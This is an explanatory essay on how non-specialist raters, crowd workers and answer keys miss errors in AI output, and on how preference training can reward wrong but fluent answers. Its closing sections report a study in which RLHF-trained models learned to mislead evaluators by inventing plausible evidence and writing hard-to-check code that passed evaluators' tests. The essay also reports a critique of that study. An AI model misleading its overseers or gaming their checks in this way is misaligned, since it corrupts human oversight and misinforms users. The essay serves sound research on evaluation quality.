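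For the answer key, Beck and colleagues used a benchmark that Beck, Steinberg and colleagues had built in *Addressing data gaps in sustainability reporting* (2025) from 139 sustainability reports. Experts had labelled it in two steps. Measured against their labels, the workers' success depended heavily on what they had to notice:

| What the worker had to recognise | Workers who judged it correctly |
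|---|---|
| A digit error in the suggested value | 82% |
| A value taken from the cell for another year or scope | about 77% |
| A value that broke the definitions in the rules | 31% |
| A correct value that required knowledge of Scope 2 accounting | 21% |

Both of the low scores are below the 50% that workers would average by guessing on a yes-or-no question. People who know that they don't know an answer will guess, and some will be right, so most of these workers evidently had a bad reason for their verdict.

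About 69% of workers accepted the value that broke the definitions, which researchers call *undercorrection*, and about 79% rejected the correct Scope 2 value, which is *overcorrection*. Too much trust in the AI could explain the acceptances but not the rejections. More likely, workers in both cases compared the suggestion with whichever number in the table looked right to them.

The Scope 2 item came from a BlackBerry report. Judging it depended on knowing that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways, which the rules did not mention. The *location-based* method uses the average emissions of the local electricity grid, while the *market-based* method reflects the contracts under which the company buys its power. A firm that buys certified wind power can therefore correctly report a large location-based figure and a tiny market-based one. The data behind the answer key, *Gold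 Standard and Annotation Dataset for CO2 Emissions Annotation*, records the two separately. The summary on the workers' screens defined Scope 2 only as emissions from purchased electricity, so a careful worker could follow it exactly and still reject the right value.

The score of 31% is perhaps more worrying, because in that case the rules were on the screen. Besides reading the definition, the worker had to recognize that the number in front of him fell outside it, which people usually learn to do by working with such numbers.

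Each of the two low scores comes from a single table, so neither reliably estimates how often outsiders fail on conceptual questions in general. Another awkward table might have produced a score of 15% or 45%. But the drop from around 80% is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size, and it fits what the tables required.

Beck and colleagues calculated the workers' overall accuracy from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. It was about two thirds, only slightly better than the 57% a worker would have scored by rejecting every suggestion without looking.

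A supervisor would have had trouble telling correct judgments from incorrect ones by how long they took. Workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not. Those who spent longer on the whole task were somewhat more accurate once the researchers controlled for other factors, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero.

### Effort, money and attitudes

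Beck and colleagues also had half of the workers type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to supply corrections rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more wrong values through but also rejected fewer right ones. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Their raw accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other workers, and there was no difference in the fuller statistical model.

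This trade-off might suit a company filling a large database, but it would be a bad one for drug doses, where accepting a wrong value is usually worse than questioning a correct one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of workers judge the suggestions and a different group correct those the first group rejects, so that nobody gets extra work for disagreeing.

The researchers had expected first impressions to matter. The first three suggestions were all correct for some workers and all wrong for the others, but this had no clear effect on how they judged the next seven. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10%, on top of £1.95 for the task, had no clear effect either. Beck and colleagues think the workers may already have been doing their best, in which case a bonus could not make up for the knowledge they lacked. That is plausible, given which tables they failed on. The bonus may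 also have been too small and too unlikely to change how they worked.

Attitudes to AI made more difference. About a week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered six questions about their views on AI and automation. Those with favourable views accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. More than half of all the workers had not taken the survey, and they performed much like those with favourable views. This matters because employers rarely ask annotators what they think of AI.

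An employer might not improve its raters by making them more suspicious. The researchers measured attitudes without changing them, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that help them read tables. More than half of the scored suggestions were also wrong, which gave suspicious raters an advantage. If a system is right 95% of the time, habitually rejecting its output could easily do more harm than good.

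The experiment can't show how much the words "according to the AI" contributed, because every worker saw them and no group judged the same values without the label or filled in the tables unaided. Its subjects were also crowd workers, not professionals from another field. A civil engineer would probably catch more of the values taken from the wrong cell, but would be no more likely to know that Scope 2 has two versions.

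### The effect of a confident tone

An outsider can compare the numbers in a table, but prose often gives him little to judge by except its manner. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested what happens when only the manner is supposed to change. They had five language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to sound cautious, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and others included one to sound authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers then marked errors in the responses, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

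| Tone of the response | Factual errors according to crowd workers | Factual errors according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The percentages are shares of responses, excluding refusals. The crowd workers reported fewer errors than the authors did for all three tones. They also ranked the tones in exactly the reverse of the authors' order, so a company that used their ratings to choose its chatbot's tone would pick the one with the most errors.

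The workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses and a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. Few people could check a how-to guide properly in that time, so haste may account for some of the missed errors, but it doesn't obviously explain why the workers missed more when the tone was assertive.

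Cautious responses tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, which may be why the authors found fewer errors in them. But this can't explain why the crowd workers found more. Hosking and colleagues concede that their own marks are not strictly unbiased, and a check by people who didn't know the hypothesis would have been stronger evidence. Instructing the models to use long words and technical terms hardly changed the workers' estimate of factual errors, so the results don't support the idea that any impressive style makes workers miss errors.

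In the same study, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a response that belonged to a different prompt, as an attention check. Workers rated the misplaced response lower more than 97% of the time. They also marked it as containing more factual errors, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Pairing a response with the wrong prompt doesn't make its statements any less true, so the workers had inferred factual errors from the obvious mismatch.

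Separate workers gave each response an overall score. A refusal to answer, which anyone can notice without knowing the subject, lowered that score most. Factual errors lowered it much less.

### Lay readers of medical answers

Patients are outsiders too, and they may act on what they conclude. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took real questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online medical service. They generated a second set of replies with GPT-3, an early large language model, and four physicians sorted these into high and low accuracy. Members of the public then read a mix of both doctors' and AI replies without knowing who or what had written them.

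Participants judged 81% of the doctors' replies valid, compared with 95% of the high-accuracy AI replies and 87% of the low-accuracy AI replies. The difference between the doctors' replies and the low-accuracy AI replies was not statistically significant. Participants also said they would be about equally likely to follow the advice in all three cases. In a separate experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each reply. They were right about half the time, and they were no more confident in their right guesses than in their wrong ones.

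One of the questions was whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, a condition in which air gets trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and that the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help, "but this is not guaranteed". A reader who had never heard of the condition would find nothing odd in that answer. It even sounds modest, but a hedged answer can still be wrong, which is a reason not to take the lesson from Hosking and colleagues too far.

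The participants reported that the doctors' replies were harder to understand. Several of the replies that Shekar and colleagues print contain typing errors and broken sentences, as one might expect from busy people writing on a forum, and a reader who distrusts messy writing will rate such replies lower.

The finding is less alarming than the paper's title suggests, because replies labeled "low accuracy" were not always wrong. A reply could get that label because most of the physicians answered "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate. The physicians also appear to have known that they were judging an AI. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source of each reply rated the AI's replies lower than the doctors', while the ratings of physicians who did not know showed no significant difference. Some of the replies that the public was supposed to reject may therefore have been no worse than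 the doctors'.

The participants were also only imagining that they were patients. Someone with a real lump or prescription might read more carefully, or might accept whatever sounds reassuring. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3 did, but we can't infer from this whether readers would catch the ones that remain. Those may be harder to catch if the crude errors disappear first.

Some training in the subject may not solve the problem. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) recruited people with degrees in seven fields, from physics to law, to compare GPT-4's answers to Reddit questions with the most popular human answers. The graduates preferred GPT-4's answer 81% of the time. Sachdeva and colleagues suspect that fluency was one reason. But the graduates also marked fewer errors in GPT-4's answers overall, so fluency can't have been the only reason, and the preference may have been largely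 deserved.

The graduates' low agreement with one another is harder to dismiss. On the questions that more than one of them judged, agreement averaged 0.36 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It was 0.59 in law but 0.01 in physics, where one graduate's preference was almost useless for predicting another's. The sample for each field was small, and the choice between two good answers may be partly a matter of taste. Even so, an employer who relies on a degree in the subject may be hiring someone who can judge the work no better than an outsider.

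### Where outsiders do well

However, there is respectable evidence that outsiders can match or beat specialists. The best known is from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political and economic forecasts from experts for many years. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that specialists forecasting in their own field were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields. Their way of thinking mattered more, and forecasters who drew on many ideas and admitted doubt did better than those who explained everything by one big theory.

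Tetlock's outsiders were competent non-specialists in the strict sense, so his result is more relevant here than most studies of crowd workers. But they matched the specialists partly because the specialists forecast badly. Simple statistical rules often did better than either group. Specialists learn few clear lessons from politics, since events seldom repeat and a failed prediction is easy to excuse. A cardiologist who prescribes the same drug every week learns much more from experience, and there is no reason to expect an outsider to match her.

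In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (2010), Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied scientific problems that companies had posted online for anyone to solve. They found that people were more likely to produce a winning solution when the problem was further from their own field.

Somebody else could test the proposals, though, as with the roofers' ideas for the skaters' safety gear, so a chemist's bad idea about a biology problem did the company little harm. If a rater is wrong, there may be nobody to check his work and find the mistake.

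The case for cheap annotation owes much to *Cheap and Fast – But is it Good?* (Snow et al., 2008), which compared crowd workers with experts on simple language tasks, such as rating the emotion in a headline or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Combining several workers' labels gave results about as good as an expert's, although combining labels helps only under certain conditions. The workers weren't linguists, but they knew English and had read headlines for years, so it is doubtful whether they should count as non-specialists for a task like rating headlines.

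Feedback is one thing that separates some of these successes from the failures. A forecaster who says a government will fall by June knows in July whether he was right. In the forecasting tournaments Tetlock later helped run, volunteers received scores and could learn from them. An annotator who approves a wrong dose will probably never find out, so checking a thousand more may make him faster but no more accurate.

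An outsider can also check an answer without understanding it if there is a way to test it, but the check is only as reliable as the test. A rater who can't program can still run a piece of code and catch errors that make it crash, but will miss a security hole that doesn't show when the program runs.

A task is also safer when nothing important depends on rules that specialists take for granted. Written instructions can supply some of those rules, but most workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment accepted a value that broke a written definition they had in front of them. So people must also be able to apply the rules without a specialist's experience.

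Judging beforehand whether a task meets that condition is hard. Beck and colleagues chose emissions tables partly because each had a true answer that followed from clear rules and, they believed, required no specialist knowledge. They had the experts' answer key when they picked the ten tables, but they still included the BlackBerry table. They later wrote that a different report could have been more informative, since crowd workers were unlikely to know about the two versions of Scope 2. An employer deciding which questions need a specialist will usually have no answer key.

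## Why more annotators do not remove a shared mistake

An employer without an answer key usually gives the same item to several people and keeps the label that most of them choose. This is called *majority voting*. It is cheap, doesn't require anyone who knows the answer, and is supported by a famous theorem. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group voting on a question with two possible answers. He assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters make their mistakes independently. Under these assumptions, the majority is right more often than any single voter, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

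Condorcet's jury theorem also shows that if each voter is right less than half of the time, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

The crowd workers who checked emissions figures for Beck and colleagues fell on both sides of that line, at 82% for a digit error and 31% for a value that broke the written definitions. If three such workers vote on a digit error, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are. With p as the chance that one worker is right, that gives:

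p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.551 + 0.363 ≈ 0.91

The same calculation for both kinds of error, with up to five voters, gives these chances of a correct majority:

| Independent voters | Digit error | Value that broke the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.18 |

Beck and colleagues did not test voting, so this is only an illustration. Under these conditions, an employer who bought five opinions instead of one would catch more typing errors but fewer conceptual ones, and would probably trust the result more in both cases.

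Most batches of work contain both kinds of item, which makes the danger harder to see. Suppose that half of a batch consists of digit errors and half of broken definitions, and that a single worker is right about 56.5% of the time overall. A majority vote of five workers gets 96% of the first half right and 18% of the second, or 57% overall, so the employer pays five times as much for almost no gain in accuracy. Because a single worker's overall accuracy is above one half, applying Condorcet's theorem to the whole batch would give a higher figure for five workers, about 62%. The theorem doesn't apply there, because the workers all find the same items hard and so are not independent across the batch.

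### How many votes a group really has

Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, r. It is 0 when one judge's mistakes give no clue to another's, and 1 when the judges always make their mistakes together. Averaging the opinions of n independent judges cuts the random variation to 1/n of what a single judge would show. If every pair of judges has the correlation r, averaging cuts it only to (1 + (n − 1)r)/n, because the part they share doesn't cancel out. The group is therefore worth a smaller number of independent judges:

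effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between voters' errors is r = 0.4, five voters count as about 1.9 independent voters and ten count as about 2.2. The total can't exceed 1/r, or 2.5, however many voters are added. The employer therefore benefits much more from the second opinion, which adds about 0.43 of an independent voter, than from the tenth, which adds about 0.03.

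Even this formula can overstate the benefit of adding workers, because it measures how much random variation averaging removes, not how likely the majority is to be right. In the mixed batch, the difference in difficulty produces a correlation of about 0.26, so five workers count as about 2.4 independent ones. Yet their majority was hardly more accurate than one worker.

Non-specialists are especially likely to make the same mistakes. Five engineers who check a dose of lisinopril will probably read the same web page and miss the same warning. They also share instructions and time limits. Specialists can share a mistake too, for instance if they all learned from a guideline that is now out of date. But on questions their training covers, they are less likely to be wrong more than half the time, the point at which adding voters starts to make the majority's answer less reliable.

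### Agreement and accuracy

To measure how far annotators share mistakes, an employer would need to know the right answers. It is much easier to measure *inter-annotator agreement*, which is how often annotators give the same item the same label. Raw agreement can be misleading, though. Two people who each tick "accurate" at random 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of items without reading any of them. *Cohen's kappa*, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

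κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 when the annotators always agree.

Suppose two engineers check 100 chatbot answers about drug doses. They mark an answer "accurate" if the dose matches a reference page, and neither knows that some answers need a warning about kidney function.

| Verdict of the two engineers | Answers | Answers on which the verdict was right |
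|---|---|---|
| Both said "accurate" | 70 | 40 |
| Both said "inaccurate" | 28 | 28 |
| They disagreed | 2 | Each engineer was right once |

The two engineers agree on 98 of the 100 answers. Each marked 71 as accurate and 29 as inaccurate, so they would agree by chance on 0.71² + 0.29², or about 59%. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.59)/(1 − 0.59), or about 0.95, which most researchers would call almost perfect. But each engineer was right about only 69 answers, and both approved 30 that lacked a warning. A third engineer with the same reference page would have approved those 30 too.

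Kappa can't detect a shared mistake because its formula doesn't use the right answers. If two people disagree on 40 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average accuracy can't be above 80%. But high agreement doesn't show that they were accurate. It is good evidence that they weren't guessing or clicking at random, though they may have been carefully applying the same wrong idea.

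Pre-annotation makes high agreement even less informative. Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no labels, and who make their mistakes independently, will agree on 68% of items. If a program that is also right 80% of the time proposes every label and both annotators accept all its proposals, their agreement rises to 100% but their accuracy stays at 80%. Real annotators reject some suggestions, and a program that is better than they are can make them more accurate. But agreement would rise even if accuracy didn't, so the employer can't use it to tell whether accuracy has improved.

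Researchers can prevent a proposed answer from leading annotators to the same mistake by hiding it from them. In an audit for *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026), three reviewers examined 400 pairs of cases in which a single piece of evidence had changed. They could not see the intended result, the verdicts of AI models or one another's answers until they had given their own. They concluded that 389 of the pairs contained the intended change. But the audit took the original labels as correct, so it can't establish that every label was, as the paper notes.

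*MisleadQA* (2026), which tests how models cope with misleading context, has a similar limit. Two annotators reviewed each of 150 sampled items, and both passed 149. They checked whether the researchers had built each item as planned, and took its facts as given. Both papers disclose this, but a reader who saw only the 99% figure could easily mistake it for the accuracy of the answers.

### Humanity's Last Exam

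Specialists wrote the best-known answer key with this kind of problem. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in more than a hundred subjects, organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author.

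Before submitting a question, a contributor had to try it on several leading AI models. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question, but one model could answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since it might have guessed. About 13,000 questions from more than 70,000 attempts went on to human reviewers, who had graduate degrees and chose submissions in their own domain. Each question received one to three reviews. The organisers and a group of the better reviewers then made the final selection.

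The organisers estimated that a review would take three to five minutes. They asked reviewers to check whether the answer "makes sense as a possible response to the question", and said it was "okay" if a reviewer lacked the knowledge to do so or would need more than five minutes to solve the question. Reviewers could mark a question "unsure" if the answer didn't convince them, but they weren't expected to work it out. Three reviews would not have made up for this, because all three reviewers were allowed to skip checking that the answer was correct.

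In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, reported that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam conflicted with published research. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), the company examined 321 questions using its own agent and independent experts. It found support for about half of the official answers and classed about a fifth as "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on interpretation.

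One disputed question asked how long a single-dose ampule of medicine stays usable after being punctured in a sterile environment. The official answer was one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert read the American standard as allowing an hour only for vials, so that staff must use an ampule immediately. FutureHouse suspected that a presentation slide had caused the confusion, and noted that AI research tools often get the one-hour answer from the same slide. Anyone who checked the answer with two or three of those tools might have found that they all agreed with it.

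### Authors, incentives and reviewers

If FutureHouse is right about the ampule, whoever wrote the question misread a standard, a mistake a pharmacist could make as easily as an engineer. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models fail. That incentive can fill a benchmark with wrong answers even if contributors are no more careless than usual, because a model that answers correctly will appear to have failed if the answer key is wrong.

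Suppose that contributors write 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 50. If the models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, 190 of those survive the test, along with nearly all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of wrong answers therefore rises from 5% to about 21% before any reviewer sees the questions. These numbers are invented, but any test that keeps only the questions models get "wrong" will have a similar effect. The prizes may have made the problem worse, since a contributor whose answer differed from every model's had a financial reason to conclude that the models were mistaken.

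The reviewers let many of these errors through but did not create them. None of the published accounts attributes the missed errors to reviewers working outside their fields. Some may have been, since a graduate degree in biology doesn't cover what adult snakeflies eat, the subject of another disputed question. But even an entomologist would have struggled to settle that question in five minutes.

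### Why one check found 29% and another 18%

After FutureHouse's report, Phan and colleagues, who organised the benchmark, ran their own review of its biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Most of the gap between this figure and FutureHouse's comes from how the two groups counted. Phan and colleagues used several reviewers and argue that a question's author should also have the chance to reply. When they instead counted every question to which even one expert objected, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method, their figure rose to 25%. The remaining gap of four points is only slightly larger than FutureHouse's margin of error.

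The groups also disagreed about what makes an answer right. FutureHouse compared the answers with published papers. Phan and colleagues replied that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which outsiders may not find in the literature, and that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. This is a fair defence of individual questions, but if only the contributor can check an answer, everyone who uses the benchmark is relying on one person's word.

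Both 18% and 25% measure disagreement, so neither is strictly an error rate. Counting every objection includes mistaken ones, but requiring a consensus may throw out an objection that was correct. Phan and colleagues describe several cases in which one reviewer knew of something essential to confirming an answer, such as a decades-old paper, that the others had missed. That reviewer would have lost a simple vote, and could change the result only because the process let her show the others what she knew.

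For the benchmark as a whole, the organisers report an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4%, but they give conflicting accounts of who the experts were. The 2025 preprint says that expert reviewers from leading research universities examined two samples of 300 questions. The *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), says that students from top universities solved questions in full, and gives the size of each sample as 200. Few readers would expect the "experts" to be students, though these may have been advanced students in the right subjects, and solving a question is a far better check than looking at it for five minutes.

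### Later audits

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions with outside experts, AI models and their own reviewers, most of whom worked with or for the Chinese company Alibaba. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Many revisions corrected only an answer's explanation, which does not affect a model's score, and "uncertain" often meant that the team lacked the expertise or evidence to decide, so one cannot infer from these counts that three quarters of the answers were wrong.

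Some of the corrections are also open to argument. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. One question was how often the drafts would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than always, because computer chips introduce small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is what the theory implies. An engineer who has watched such a system run might prefer the original answer, so the fault may be in the question's wording, which left unclear whether it was about theory or practice.

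The revisions raised every model's score, so the faulty questions had made all of them look weaker. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, went from 33% to 43% on the whole test. The order of the seven models in the main results stayed the same, except that the revisions broke one tie. The gaps between them did change, and DeepSeek's model gained almost four points more than Google's.

Zhai and colleagues treat the improvement in scores as evidence that their revisions were right, but this evidence is weaker than it seems because they had used leading models' answers to help find faulty questions and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but scores would also have risen if those experts sometimes accepted a mistake that many models share.

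Errors can survive expert vetting even in mathematics, where a proof can settle a dispute. FrontierMath is a set of problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update released on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The website Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Epoch used an AI-assisted review. Epoch does not attribute the errors to non-specialists, and its count doesn't separate wrong answers from other faults. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours to solve, so vetting one properly takes about as long.

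*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) also rewarded questions that AI models got wrong, accepting only those that at most three of five models could answer. Each contributor had to write out a full solution, and in several cases this alone exposed a mistake. Many contributors revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after reading the models' replies, even when the question had already qualified. Later, contributors could read one another's questions and solutions, and their discussions exposed more errors, some of them major. Questions that no model had solved went back to their contributors for another check. This is sensible because those questions are the most likely to have wrong answers, but a contributor who misunderstood something once may well misunderstand it again.

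## How mistaken ratings enter training and automatic grading

A wrong rating used in training can change the answers a model gives to everybody, whereas a wrong entry in an answer key only lowers its score by a mark. Ratings usually reach a chatbot through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will choose, and developers then train the chatbot to write answers the second model scores highly.

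### From a choice to a score

A rater typically sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that seems better. The record of that choice is a *preference label*. The simplest label contains the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not the rater's reasons. So if a cardiologist picks an answer because the dose is right and an engineer picks the same answer because it reads well, their labels are identical.

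The second model is the reward model, which gives every answer a number, r. To turn two such numbers into a prediction, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If the two answers have the same score, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. If A is one point ahead, it predicts that 73% will choose A. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions. During training, a program adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

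Suppose that answer A states the wrong dose of lisinopril in polished prose and answer B states the right one flatly. Of the non-specialists who compare them, 60% prefer A. The formula fits these choices best when it predicts 0.6, which happens when

rA − rB = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

So the wrong answer gets the higher reward. Nothing in the data shows that the 40% were right, and ten times as many raters from the same pool would only measure the 0.41 gap more precisely.

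Specialists can reverse the ranking if there are enough of them. Say that they prefer the wrong answer only 10% of the time and supply a share s of the comparisons. The wrong answer then wins this fraction of all comparisons:

0.6(1 − s) + 0.1s = 0.6 − 0.5s

This falls below one half only when s is greater than 0.2.

| Comparisons from specialists | Comparisons the wrong answer wins | Its lead in reward |
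|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | +0.41 |
| 10% | 55% | +0.20 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 |

If a company sent one comparison in ten to a cardiologist, the wrong answer's lead would halve, but training would still reward it. If 80% of non-specialists preferred the wrong answer, specialists would have to supply more than 43% of the comparisons for the right answer to come out ahead.

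These thresholds apply to a single pair of answers that many people have judged. In practice a pair may get only one label, and the reward model has to generalise from other pairs, which could make its mistakes more or less likely. Labels from a few cardiologists might improve how it scores doses in thousands of similar answers. But it also learns from labels in every other subject, including many where the more fluent answer was better, and those could outweigh the cardiologists' labels.

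### From a score to a habit

In the last stage the chatbot generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If β is the weight of that penalty, the ideal result of training is

new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((rA − rB) / β)

If a chatbot originally gave the right and wrong doses equally often, training with β = 1 makes it give the wrong dose 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred that dose. With β = 0.1, the odds of it giving the wrong dose rise to about 58 to 1, or about 98% of the time. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the calculation shows how a chatbot can learn to give an answer almost every time when only a narrow majority of raters preferred it. A patient who asks about lisinopril won't know that four in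 ten raters preferred the right dose.

### Training models to convince people

The example assumes that raters favour a particular wrong answer. A further worry is that training will teach a model how to make wrong answers convincing in general. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set out to test this, and distinguished three kinds of reward:

- The *true reward* is what developers actually want, such as a correct answer.
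- The *human reward* is the verdict of a person who checks the answer in limited time.
- The *training reward* is an automatic score that imitates such verdicts, because asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much.

A model can raise its training reward without fooling anyone. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a model trained to score well on an automatic measure of summaries wrote summaries that people could barely read, so the problem was obvious to anyone who looked. The problem is harder to notice when the human reward also rises and only the true reward stays the same.

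Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Each problem had an average of 34 tests, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. The "task-specific" model imitated people's verdicts on arguments of this kind. The "general" model was built from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt and choose between two models' answers. For programming, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. The checkers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded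 any program that passed the two easiest tests in the set.

The evaluators were capable. For the reading task, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and kept the 35 who did well enough in a trial. For programming, they kept 10 of 20 students, all experienced in Python. Readers had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them, and programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. No evaluator knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

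| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

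Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The acceptance rates come from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so they don't reflect a change in which questions it failed.

The errors weren't due to a lack of effort. Readers used their full three minutes on both models' answers. Programmers spent slightly longer (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests when checking programs written after RLHF than when checking those written before it.

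After RLHF, the models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. Before it, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. One evaluator shown made-up economic figures wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was correct. Programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed every test the evaluator thought of but only 27% of the full set. The earlier program passed 58% of the full set but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

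As a check, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on the true reward. Correctness improved, and the models' wrong outputs misled people much less often. They also tried an automatic detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model built to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model.

### Short of time, or short of knowledge

The reading task required no specialist knowledge, and the passage contained everything these evaluators needed. But a passage of that length takes most people more than ten minutes to read, so the evaluators had to rely partly on the model's argument. The engineer checking a dose also relies on the argument, because he doesn't know enough to judge the dose itself.

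With half an hour to read the passage, most of Wen and colleagues' readers would probably have found the right answer, but the engineer might spend that long on an answer about lisinopril and still not realize that kidneys matter. The study therefore makes it plausible that training on non-specialists' verdicts rewards persuasive mistakes, but it doesn't show how strong the effect would be. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare evaluators of different ability.

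The models were also small and are now old. Each had about seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the reading model was a version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. A stronger model can more often earn a high reward by answering correctly, but when it can't, its failure may be harder to detect.

### A dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had wanted to build on the study, raised a more serious challenge. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the study's code and found two problems in the reading task that the original paper had not mentioned.

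The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could not check whether an argument was true and could reward only how plausible it sounded. The model in training also had too little information, because the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and by its count 86–88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough to determine the answer. When they reran the training, the model settled into choosing "A" almost every time, or "B" almost every time, and arguing for that answer.

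They then repaired the setup for the general reward. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the new model but cut the passage again, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the training reward climbed. The original result therefore also depended on something other than the missing text.

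Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they had withheld the passage on purpose because real raters don't have time to check a long article either. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

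The critics are right about the main point, which is that the paper presented an unusual setup as ordinary practice. Few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer, since all it can learn from them is how to sound right. The reading results are therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

Their repair does not refute other parts of the study. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators, who *had* seen the passage and still accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. The programming task had milder faults: the code cut off roughly a third of the problems and limited the length of solutions. This may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if it explained most of the effect in that task.

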